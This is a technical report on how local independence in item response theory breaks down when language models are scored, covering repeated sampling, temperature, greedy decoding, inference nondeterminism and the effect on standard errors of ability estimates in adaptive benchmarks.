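# Violations of local independence when the test-taker is a sampled language model

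## Ability estimates, adaptive tests and the assumption of local independence

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. The models use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the theory's foundations to books by Georg Rasch (1960) and by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick (1968). Large school surveys such as PISA, which compares students across countries, use the theory to report their results. Researchers have recently applied it to language models. A benchmark of several thousand questions is expensive to run, and good estimates of what each question measures allow a short test to replace the long one.

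Nearly all of these methods assume what psychometricians call local independence, which means that once a test-taker's ability is fixed, the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) gives a human example of a violation, a timed exam in which a candidate who fails to reach one question also fails to reach the later ones. With a language model, an evaluator can also ask the same question a hundred times, wrap every question in the same prompt format, or generate hundreds of questions from a single template. Some of these practices violate local independence and others only appear to. The difference matters because the usual standard error of an ability estimate relies on the assumption.

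### Items, ability and the two-parameter model

An item is one scored question or task, and an item bank is the set of items a test draws from. Each answer here is scored as right (1) or wrong (0). Ability, written θ, is the single number that the item response model assigns to a test-taker. Its scale has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the mean ability in the population of test-takers to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

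The two-parameter logistic model, which goes back to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker solves the item half the time. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability of success P rises around that point. The logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), called the logit, is a linear function of ability θ: logit(P) = a(θ − b).

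For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker with ability θ = 1 has a logit of 1.5, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 1/1.223 = 0.818. A test-taker with θ = 0 solves the same item with probability 0.5, and one with θ = −1 with probability 0.182. On a less discriminating item, with a = 0.5 and the same b, the test-taker at θ = 1 succeeds with probability only 0.622. Two common variants are the Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination, and the three-parameter model, which adds a floor for guessing, since even a very weak test-taker gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

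Before analysts can score a new test-taker this way, they must estimate the item parameters, a step called calibration. They collect the answers of many language models to the items and find the parameters under which those answers are most probable. The samples are often small by the standards of educational testing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of formal proofs, calibrates tasks of up to several hundred items on 24 models. Each item's two parameters are therefore estimated from 24 right-or-wrong answers, and the paper warns that discrimination in particular can be fragile in that setting. After calibration, analysts treat a and b as known, so a new model can answer any subset of the bank and still receive an ability estimate on the common scale.

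### What local independence says

Local independence is a statement about joint probabilities. For answers y₁, y₂, … , yₙ to n different items it requires that

P(y₁, y₂, … , yₙ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ)

where the bar means "given". If a model of known ability solves one item with probability 0.818 and another with probability 0.5, it must solve both with probability 0.409. Local dependence is any association between answers that remains after ability is fixed.

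The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry gave the standard illustration of local independence in 1968, using a survey rather than a test. Suppose that the survey asks 1,000 people whether they read journal A and whether they read journal B, and records their education.

| Group | People | Read A | Read B | Read both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 260 | 200 |
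| High education | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Low education | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In the whole sample, 52% of those who read A also read B, compared with 28% of those who don't read A. Education accounts for all of this association, because within each education group the number who read both is exactly the number expected if reading A and reading B were independent.

The example becomes item response theory if language models replace readers, items replace journals and ability replaces education. Across a pool of strong and weak models, answers to different items are highly correlated because strong models get most of them right. This correlation is harmless, and it makes ability measurable. Local independence is violated only if answers are still correlated among models of equal ability.

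*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that local independence can fail even when each item is sent in a fresh conversation and the model has no record of its earlier answers. Two items can both depend on a factor that ability leaves out, and success on one is then evidence about success on the other, even at a fixed ability. The paper's example is a proof-writing task whose problems come in families. A model that has the right trick for one problem tends to solve the related ones, and a model without it tends to fail them all, so the analysis uses a separate statistical model for each family. In a proof-checking task from the same benchmark, the family seems to matter much less than the length of the proof and the size of the formulas.

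*Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) uses terms from Chen and Thissen (1997) for the two routes: surface dependence, where a later answer simply copies an earlier one, and underlying dependence, where an unmodelled latent variable affects both. Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents the copying but doesn't remove the dependence caused by the latent variable.

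No real test strictly satisfies local independence. Two quite different mathematics problems may both require Pythagoras' theorem, and a test-taker who has never learned it will miss both. Analysts therefore treat local independence as an idealization that tests satisfy to varying degrees, and the useful question is how much dependence remains and how it affects the ability estimate.

### Additive information and the nominal standard error

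The product form is what makes precision easy to compute. To estimate ability, an analyst writes down the probability of the observed answers as a function of θ, which is the likelihood, and finds the θ that makes it largest. Under local independence the likelihood is a product over items, and its logarithm is a sum:

log L(θ) = Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

If this curve is flat near its peak, many abilities fit the answers almost equally well, so a sharper peak gives a more precise estimate. Fisher information is the expected curvature, so it measures how much an answer narrows the ability estimate. For one item in the two-parameter model, it equals a²P(1 − P). The curvature of a sum is the sum of the curvatures, so a test's information is the total over its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of that total. Winsteps' *Information*, a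 page from the manual of a widely used Rasch program, gives the same rule. In this report, "nominal standard error" refers to this value, which assumes local independence.

An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a, so doubling a quadruples the information. Information also depends on how closely the item's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, because P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. For one proof-writing problem, with a = 1.53 and b = 1.19, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* computes an information of 0.58 for a model at θ = 1.2, about the level of Gemini 3. The same problem yields less than 0.08 for a model at θ = −1, about the level of Grok-3, because the weaker model will almost surely fail it and the result will therefore add little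 to the estimate of its ability.

If a model takes a test of 40 items, each with a = 1.5, and has probability 0.5 of solving each one, every item contributes 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625 to the test information. The total is 22.5, so the nominal standard error is 1/√22.5 = 0.211. That is about a fifth of the standard deviation of ability in the population, and a 95% interval extends roughly 0.41 on either side of the estimate. Halving the standard error would take 160 such items.

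Counting right answers leads to the same figure. The model should get 20 of the 40 items right on average. Each answer has variance 0.25, so the count has variance 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Near this point, the expected count rises by 40 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 15 per unit of ability, so an error of 3.16 in the count corresponds to an error of 3.16/15 = 0.211 in ability. The variance of 10 depends on local independence, because variances add up only if the answers do not covary at fixed ability. If they covary positively, the standard deviation of the count is more than 3.16 and the true error exceeds 0.211. The formula still returns 0.211, because it depends only on a and P.

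### The adaptive loop

A fixed test spends many of its items badly, on questions far too easy or far too hard for the model at hand. If the model had a 0.9 chance on every item instead of 0.5, each would carry 0.2025 units of information, and reaching a standard error of 0.211 would take 112 items instead of 40. An adaptive test avoids the waste by choosing each item in the light of the answers so far:

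1. Start from a provisional ability estimate, usually 0.
2. Compute the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and pick the item with the most.
3. Put that item to the model and score the answer.
4. Re-estimate ability from all the answers collected so far.
5. Recompute the nominal standard error. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go back to step 2.

An item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of solving it, so the loop settles on items that the model solves about half the time. This is why the 40-item example has P = 0.5 throughout. The share of right answers in an adaptive test therefore means little by itself. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies the procedure to successive runs of a language model agent, warns that the raw pass rate on the selected questions may not resemble the pass rate on the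 whole benchmark.

Adaptive testing of language models is now common in research. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ATLAS, which stops at a target standard error. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that stops after a fixed number of items. Others have applied the method to medical benchmarking (2026), and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends it to answers with continuous scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety tests and also builds short fixed tests from items ranked by their total information across models.

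Step 4 multiplies probabilities and step 5 adds information, so both assume local independence. Calibration does too, and Hofmann and colleagues state the assumption explicitly when they fit their item parameters.

### An equation with room for dependence

In the two-parameter model, all test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering a given item correctly, but actual language models with the same ability differ in that chance. The solve probability is the chance that a given model, with fixed settings and a fixed prompt, answers a given item correctly. For a human test-taker, this probability is largely hypothetical. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless independent sittings of the same test, which, as Chen and colleagues note, requires imagining that the person forgets the items each time. An evaluator can approximate these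 repeated sittings with a language model by opening a new conversation for each attempt.

An extended equation for the solve probability adds three terms to the two-parameter model:

logit(solve probability) = a(θ − b + format effect + template effect + model-by-item effect)

Each answer is then a fresh draw that is right with the solve probability. The format effect is a shift in a model's answers shared by all items in the same prompt format. The template effect is a shift shared by all items from the same template. The model-by-item effect is a lasting deviation of one model on one item from what its ability predicts, perhaps because the item was in its training data. All three average zero across models and are in units of ability, so a format effect of −0.3 lowers the solve probability as much as a 0.3 drop in ability would. For instance, if θ = b, a = 1.5, the format effect is −0.3,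 the template effect is 0 and the model-by-item effect is 0.8, the logit is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the solve probability is 0.68, where the plain model predicts 0.5.

The equation combines terms that statisticians already use separately. As Chen and colleagues show, analysts detect questions that favour one group of people over another by adding a term for group membership inside the logit. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, gives each model a separate ability for each prompt language. A format effect takes the same form when it changes the test-taker's ability but not the difficulty of the items. Testlet models contain a similar term for groups of items that share material. The model-by-item effect has a counterpart in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020), which starts from a made-up class where two pupils solve every algebra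 item and no geometry item, while two others do the reverse. With three items of each kind, all four pupils have the same total score, and a single ability cannot distinguish them.

If an analyst could observe all three terms, local independence would hold again, because the remaining randomness is drawn anew for every answer. But the analyst conditions on θ alone, which leaves answers that share a term correlated. Suppose that two answers share a term equal to +1 for half the models of a given ability and −1 for the other half, with a = 1.5 and θ = b. The solve probability is 0.818 in one half and 0.182 in the other. A single answer is still right with probability 0.5, as the plain model predicts. Both answers are right with probability (0.818² + 0.182²)/2 = 0.351, whereas local independence requires 0.25. Their correlation at fixed ability is 0.40. The effect size is invented, and real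 ones may be much smaller. A check on single items can miss the problem because, in this example, each item fits the model perfectly and the misfit appears only when the two are examined together.

If a model is asked the same item several times, the model-by-item effect causes the same deviation in every repeat. If the whole test uses one prompt format, the format effect shifts every answer in the same direction. If all the items come from one template, they share a template effect, since a model that handles the template unusually well or badly does so on every item.

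## Temperature, greedy decoding and what counts as chance in an answer

The extended equation treats each answer as a new random draw, with the solve probability as its chance of being correct. A language model's answers are random because its tokens are sampled, and an evaluator can remove most of that randomness by using greedy decoding. It is then unclear at first what the probabilities in item response theory refer to.

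### From token probabilities to a solve probability

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token v in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(w)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens w, and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the sampler draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and rescales them to sum to 1. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) defines this procedure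 formally.

Suppose that a multiple-choice item has three options, and that the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1.

| Setting | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

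If B is the right answer, the same model solves the same item with probability 0.300 at temperature 1, 0.375 with the cut-off and 0 under greedy decoding.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The solve probability is the sum of these probabilities over all answers the grader would mark as right. Nobody can list all those answers, so evaluators estimate the sum by sampling.

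Two answers from separate conversations are independent draws from the language model's distribution, even though the tokens within each answer depend strongly on one another. Żatuchin counts this dependence between tokens among the reasons not to treat repeated answers as independent, but it isn't a reason when answers are scored right or wrong, because the item response model then receives only one score per answer.

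### Two readings of an item response probability

The two-parameter model might give a test-taker a 0.7 probability of solving an item. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguished two interpretations of this probability. Under the stochastic-subject interpretation, the chance lies within the test-taker, who would solve the item in 70% of independent attempts. Under the random-sampling interpretation, the probability describes a population of test-takers with the same ability, 70% of whom solve the item.

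Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary person, John, who has a 0.70 probability of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. On the random-sampling reading, 70% of people at John's level of intelligence are certain to answer correctly and the other 30% are certain to fail, so no individual's answer is random.

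The founders of the theory differed on what the probability of a correct answer describes. Georg Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, assigned a probability to each encounter between a subject and an item, and made the odds of success the product of a factor for the subject and a factor for the item. Birnbaum's 1968 chapter, *Some Latent Trait Models*, defines the probability for a randomly selected examinee of given ability. This definition allows randomness within the test-taker but doesn't require it, because the probability can be taken over persons alone or over persons and replications together.

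The readings give the same number if everyone of equal ability has the same probability of solving the item, an assumption psychometricians call local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues stress that it doesn't follow from the rest of the model, and that nobody can test it on people, because they remember the items. Repeated sampling makes it testable for language models, and any model-by-item effect violates it.

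### One answer per item

Such a failure does not by itself violate local independence. Suppose that an evaluator asks each item once, in a fresh conversation, and that a model's deviation on one item carries no information about its deviation on another. Write p₁ and p₂ for a model's solve probabilities on two items, and E for the average over all models of ability θ. Then

P(both right | θ) = E[p₁ × p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂]

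The first equality holds because the two draws are independent for any given model, and the second because the deviations are unrelated across items. The averages on the right are the values of the two items' curves at θ, so the product form holds.

In the earlier example, two items with a = 1.5 shared an effect of +1 or −1, and 35.1% of models solved both. If each item's sign is instead drawn independently, the four combinations of signs are equally common, and the share solving both is (0.818 + 0.182)²/4 = 0.25. This equals the product of the shares solving each item, 0.5 × 0.5.

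Averaging over the model-by-item effects flattens the item's curve. A model one unit above the item's difficulty has a logit of 3 or 0, depending on the sign of its effect, so its probability of solving the item is 0.953 or 0.5. The average is 0.726, compared with 0.818 without the effects. At its midpoint, the averaged curve is as steep as a two-parameter curve with a discrimination of 0.89 instead of 1.5. On a test of 40 such items, the nominal standard error is about 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the steeper curve. Calibration on one answer per model and item estimates the flatter curve, so the nominal standard error already allows for the effects.

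The argument holds only if the deviations are unrelated. If some models had trained on a whole block of test items, they would do better on all of those items than their ability predicts, and the answers within the block would be dependent even with only one sampled answer per item.

### Greedy decoding and reruns of the same test

Under exact greedy decoding, every solve probability is 0 or 1. The stochastic-subject reading then fails for any item whose curve lies strictly between those values. The random-sampling reading is unaffected, because it takes the curve to be the share of models at each ability that solve the item. Local independence also still holds, since the argument above applies to any values of p₁ and p₂, including 0 and 1.

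*Some Latent Trait Models* describes a limiting case in which an item's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the item's difficulty, as if the discrimination were infinite. Greedy decoding alone does not produce this jump, because all models of equal ability would also have to succeed and fail on the same items.

Rerunning a test can therefore give a misleading impression of its precision. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 items at random from a very large bank and gives them to three models. Model A solves each item with probability 0.5. Model B always solves the items in one half of the bank and never solves the rest. Model C solves each item in one half with probability 0.818 and each item in the other half with probability 0.182. All three get 50 items right on average.

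| Model | Standard deviation over new draws of 100 items | Standard deviation over reruns of the same 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Each model answers a random item correctly with probability 0.5, so the variance of a single score is 0.25 and the variance of the number correct out of 100 is 25. The models differ only in where this variance comes from. For A, it all comes from sampling the answers. For B, it comes from selecting the items, since the 100 selected may happen to include 56 that B can solve. For C, sampling the answers contributes 14.9 and selecting the items contributes 10.1.

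If B draws those 56 items, it scores 56 on every rerun, and the evaluator may conclude that the result has no error. But B would score 50% on the whole bank. The spread over reruns measures how reproducible a result is on one set of items. The standard error of ability must also include the chance variation in which items the test contains, which is the only source of chance in B's score.

The opposite mistake is to add the rerun variance to the nominal variance. The term P(1 − P) in the Fisher information already includes the rerun variance, so adding it would count the randomness of sampling twice.

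### Token probabilities in place of sampled answers

Some interfaces return token probabilities as well as text, and using them can reduce the randomness of sampling with fewer runs. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, compared the two kinds of data. They asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies or buy neither, varied one brand's price over 16 levels, and ran each prompt 1,000 times at temperature 1. From every run they recorded the choice and what they call model belief, the probabilities of the three options at the first token that reveals the decision.

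The choice and the belief agree when averaged over many runs, and Sun and Zhang prove that they must if the sampler draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The choice varied much more between runs, with a variance of 0.1109 averaged over the price levels, compared with 0.0046 for the belief. To have a 95% chance of estimating price sensitivity to within 10%, Sun and Zhang needed 93 runs per price with choices and 5 with beliefs.

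The variance of a choice is the variance of the belief plus the average variance of the final draw given the belief. The belief accounts for only 4% of the total, so almost all the randomness in this experiment arose at the deciding token, after a few words such as "I would choose". This may not hold for a model that reasons at length. If the reasoning has already fixed the answer, the deciding token has a probability near 0 or 1 in every run, and recording that probability adds almost no information to the sampled choice. Sun and Zhang also note that some interfaces hide the reasoning and that the deciding token can be hard to identify.

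The gain for measuring ability is also limited, because token probabilities remove only the randomness of sampling. If an evaluator could record exact solve probabilities for the three models above, A would score 50 on every set of items, but B's score would still vary by 5 from one draw of items to the next, and C's by 3.2. An analyst also can't enter these probabilities into the two-parameter likelihood as if they were right-or-wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a selected option, a full set of option probabilities and the probability of the correct option as different kinds of observation, and develops a response model that uses probabilities and binary answers together.

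### Ability at a given temperature

Since temperature changes solve probabilities, an ability estimate describes a model at particular settings. In the simplest case, an item with two options and a one-token answer, the logit of the solve probability is the correct token's score minus the other token's score, divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the logit.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into an item response model, in which the scale of the logistic curve corresponds to the sampling temperature. If that were true of all items, testing at a different temperature from calibration would have a predictable effect. Suppose a model has θ = 0 and the items have a = 1.5, calibrated at temperature 1. On items with b = −1, the model succeeds with probability 0.818 at temperature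 1 and 0.953 at temperature 0.5. If it were given only these easy items at the lower temperature, its ability would be estimated as 1 instead of 0. On items with b = 1, its success rate would fall from 0.182 to 0.047, and those items alone would give an estimate of −1. An equal mixture would leave the estimate at 0, but the model would do too well on the easy items and too badly on the hard ones to fit the calibrated curves. An adaptive test would be affected less, because it comes to select items with logits close to 0, and halving the temperature leaves a logit of 0 unchanged.

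Real answers rarely follow such a simple rule. In a long derivation, temperature affects the choice of every token, and a higher temperature can cause a slip or lead the model away from a wrong first approach. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well language models judge trust relationships, ran its hardest task five times at each of several temperatures. Lower temperatures gave more consistent outputs, but accuracy showed no clear relationship with temperature across models. Sun and Zhang did find that temperature changed the average answer. At one price, temperatures below 1 exaggerated the leading brand's share, while temperatures above 1 evened out the shares.

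Overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on single items changes, as in the mixture of easy and hard items. Qu and colleagues varied the temperature only in simulated data, so their results don't show how badly calibration at one temperature fits real answers at another. Evaluators cannot always avoid this mismatch. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that some reasoning models impose a default temperature and do not accept 0. A calibration pool that includes these models may therefore combine different temperature settings, and the estimated curves then describe the combination.

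### Nondeterminism at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in commercial services and ordinary inference software it often doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at temperature 0 and found that the outputs of gpt-4o-mini differed about a quarter of the time and those of llama3.1-8b less than a tenth. Higher temperatures increased the variation.

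Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the main cause of nondeterminism to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch's size. The computation is repeatable for a given batch, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control.

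To measure the effect, the laboratory asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 answers included 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the laboratory replaced the programs with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, built on this work to add a deterministic mode.

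*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that tiny rounding differences can change a greedy choice only where the leading tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities directly on several kinds of processor and with several batch sizes. The probabilities hardly varied when close to 0 or 1 but varied noticeably between 0.2 and 0.8, and the amount of variation was similar across models. *M-GATE* likewise expects the remaining variation at temperature 0 to affect only the few items with two nearly tied options. For most items, then, solve probabilities under greedy decoding should still be close to 0 or 1.

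Answers with different wording can receive the same score. Queens is part of New York City, so a grader would accept both versions of Feynman's birthplace. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using multiple-choice items in its repeated trials, since a single letter shows whether two answers agree and whether they are right. It is less clear how much benchmark scores vary between runs. *M-GATE* cites work by Atil and colleagues for changes of a few percentage points in accuracy between runs with fixed settings, while *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the same group for double-digit changes at temperature 0. The smaller figure may describe typical cases and the larger one extreme cases, since *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* cites the group for large gaps between the best and worst runs.

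### Conditions shared by many requests

Batching is a shared cause of variation in answers. If a server is busy for an hour, all the items an evaluator sends in that hour are processed under the same conditions. This could violate local independence, but only if the conditions shift the answers to different items in a consistent direction.

Rounding differences have no obvious reason to push all the affected answers in the same direction. Suppose that each run of a 100-item test takes place entirely under light or heavy server load, with equal chance, and that the load decides the answers to 10 nearly tied items. If heavy load makes 7 of them right and 3 wrong, and light load does the reverse, the score differs by 4 between the two conditions, and its standard deviation over runs is 2. Ten independent coin flips would give a standard deviation of 1.6. If 5 items went in each direction, the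 score wouldn't change. If each item's direction is random, the variance averages 2.5 over the possible combinations of directions, the same as for independent flips. One model's reruns may therefore show correlated answers even though the correlation averages to zero across models of the same ability.

Other server changes can shift most answers in the same direction. Żatuchin lists several that a provider can make without announcing a new version, including lower numerical precision, different safety layers and different routing of requests. A less precise copy of a model may do worse on nearly everything. Suppose that such a change lowers the solve probability from 0.55 to 0.45 on all 100 items, and that a run is equally likely to fall entirely before or entirely after it. The variance of the score is then 24.75 from the separate answers plus 25 from the shared condition, which gives a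 standard deviation of 7.1. The standard deviation would be 5 if each request independently had an even chance of meeting either condition.

Evaluators can also create a link between items themselves. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI lets users set a seed, the number from which the sampler generates its random draws. Using the same seed for every item may make the sampler reuse the same random numbers, and a run could then favour the letter B throughout. Items whose right answer is B would tend to be answered correctly in the same runs, even though each item was sent in a fresh conversation.

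## Asking the same item several times

A model-by-item effect makes answers dependent only when an evaluator asks the same item more than once, as many evaluators do to average out the randomness of sampling.

### Why repeats are dependent at fixed ability

Suppose half of the models with ability θ solve an item with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Given a model's own solve probability, its answers in two fresh conversations are independent.

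Two answers from the same model to the same item are dependent given θ alone, because they share the model-by-item effect. Suppose that, among models with the same θ, half have a 0.8 chance of answering the item correctly and half have a 0.2 chance. The chance that a randomly chosen model gets both answers right is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34, instead of the 0.5² = 0.25 expected under independence. After one right answer, the chance of a second is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, because the first is evidence that the model belongs to the half that does well on this item.

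In general, let p be a model's solve probability on the item. Among models of ability θ, p has mean P and variance τ². The chance of two right answers is

P(both right | θ) = E[p²] = P² + τ²

Subtracting P² leaves a covariance of τ². A single answer has variance P(1 − P) however widely p is spread, so the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two repeats at fixed ability, is

ρ = τ² / (P(1 − P))

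In the example, τ = 0.3 and P = 0.5, so ρ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If all models of equal ability have the same solve probability, ρ is 0. Under exact greedy decoding, ρ is 1 because every repeat gives the same response.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents model-by-item effects by giving each model and each item a position in a space. The logit decreases with the distance between a model and an item, so a model does better on items close to it.

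### The design effect and the ceiling on repeats

If an evaluator asks one item R times, the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of R single variances, each P(1 − P), and R(R − 1) covariances, each ρP(1 − P):

Var(number right) = R × P(1 − P) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing R by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

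effective answers = R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.36 and ten repeats, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, so the ten repeats count as 10/4.24 = 2.36 independent answers. As the number of repeats R grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.78 here. Unlimited repeats would determine the model's exact probability of solving the item, but that probability would still be an imperfect indicator of ability, because the model-by-item effect shifts it away from the item's curve.

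The 40-item test with a = 1.5 and P = 0.5 shows the consequences. The discrimination a is estimated from single answers, so it already reflects the flattening caused by model-by-item effects.

| Repeats per item | Effective answers per item | Nominal standard error, with repeats treated as new items | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.149 | 0.174 |
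| 5 | 2.05 | 0.094 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 0.067 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 0.021 | 0.128 |
| Unlimited | 2.78 | 0 | 0.126 |

If an analyst enters ten repeats of each item as 400 separate items, the information adds up to 225 and the nominal standard error is 0.067. The corrected standard error is 0.067 × √4.24 = 0.137. The nominal 95% interval extends only 0.13 either side of the estimate and contains the true ability about 66% of the time. Going from 10 to 100 repeats takes 3,600 more queries and lowers the corrected standard error by less than 0.01.

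### New items or more repeats

For a fixed number of queries, the variance of the ability estimate is proportional to the design effect, which is smallest when each item is asked once (R = 1). If new items and repeats take the same resources, new items are therefore better whenever ρ is above 0. With 400 queries, asking 40 items ten times each gives a true standard error of 0.137, while asking 400 different items of the same quality once each would give 0.067. Asking 94 items once each would be enough to reach 0.137.

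A new item has less advantage over a repeat when the remaining items are too easy or too hard for the model. In this example, a second answer to an item with P = 0.5 adds 0.47 effective answers, or 0.26 units of information. That is more than the 0.20 units from a new item that the model solves with probability 0.9, but a third answer to the first item adds only 0.15 units. An adaptive rule that can re-ask items would need these reduced values, because the usual formula treats a repeat as a new item.

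Repeats also pay when items are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of repeats for the average score on a benchmark. Adapted to ability estimation, their formula is

R* = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of an item / cost of an answer )

If ρ = 0.36 and an item costs nine times as much as an answer, the best number of times to ask each item, R*, is 4. The price of 900 answers buys 90 items asked once, 69 items asked four times, or 47 items asked ten times. These designs are worth about 90, 133 and 111 independent answers, respectively. The cost of an item includes writing, checking and calibrating it. Calibration on 24 models takes at least 24 answers per item, although all later tests share that expense.

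Zhou and colleagues applied their version to 16 models and 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. They found that five runs would be best if obtaining a new problem cost about 88 times as much as generating an answer. By the same formula, two runs are better than one only if a new problem costs more than about seven times as much as an answer. Their variance between problems includes ordinary differences in difficulty, because an average score doesn't adjust for them. An item response model does, so repeated runs should become worthwhile at a lower cost ratio when estimating ability.

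Repeated runs can remove all the error in a model's score on these 99 problems, but not in conclusions about new problems. Zhou and colleagues examined the common practice of pooling all 495 runs of a model as if they were independent. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems and about twice the correct width for conclusions about the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

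Estimating ρ also requires a few repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, explains that a design with one run per combination of system, item and judge cannot separate their interaction from chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has the same problem with agent leaderboards and must combine the highest-order interaction and run-to-run variation in a single term.

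In principle, two answers per item are enough to estimate the average τ². For each item, the analyst subtracts the predicted P from both scores and multiplies the two differences. The average of these products over many items is the estimate. Zhou and colleagues used pilots of two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the correlation between runs on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1.

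### Answers that share a conversation

Asking the item in a fresh conversation each time prevents surface dependence, or carry-over. If the evaluator repeats the item within one conversation, the model sees its first answer when it generates the second, and the first can change the second.

To see how this differs from a model-by-item effect, suppose every model of a given ability solves the item with probability 0.5 on the first attempt, so τ = 0. In a shared conversation, a right answer raises the logit of success on the next attempt by 1 and a wrong answer lowers it by 1. The second attempt then succeeds with probability 0.731 after a success and 0.269 after a failure. The correlation between the two answers is 0.46, even though the models do not differ.

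An evaluator can distinguish the two mechanisms by collecting many pairs of answers from one model to one item. If every answer comes from a fresh conversation, the answers within a pair are uncorrelated, because the model has the same probability of solving the item each time. If the two answers in a pair come from the same conversation, any carry-over appears as a correlation within the pairs.

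With carry-over, the effective number of independent answers is also not necessarily capped at 1/ρ. If each answer depends only on the one before it, the correlation between answers k attempts apart is 0.46 to the power k, which soon becomes negligible. Ten answers then count as 4.2 independent ones, and a hundred count as 37. If the model copies its first answer every time, a hundred answers count as one.

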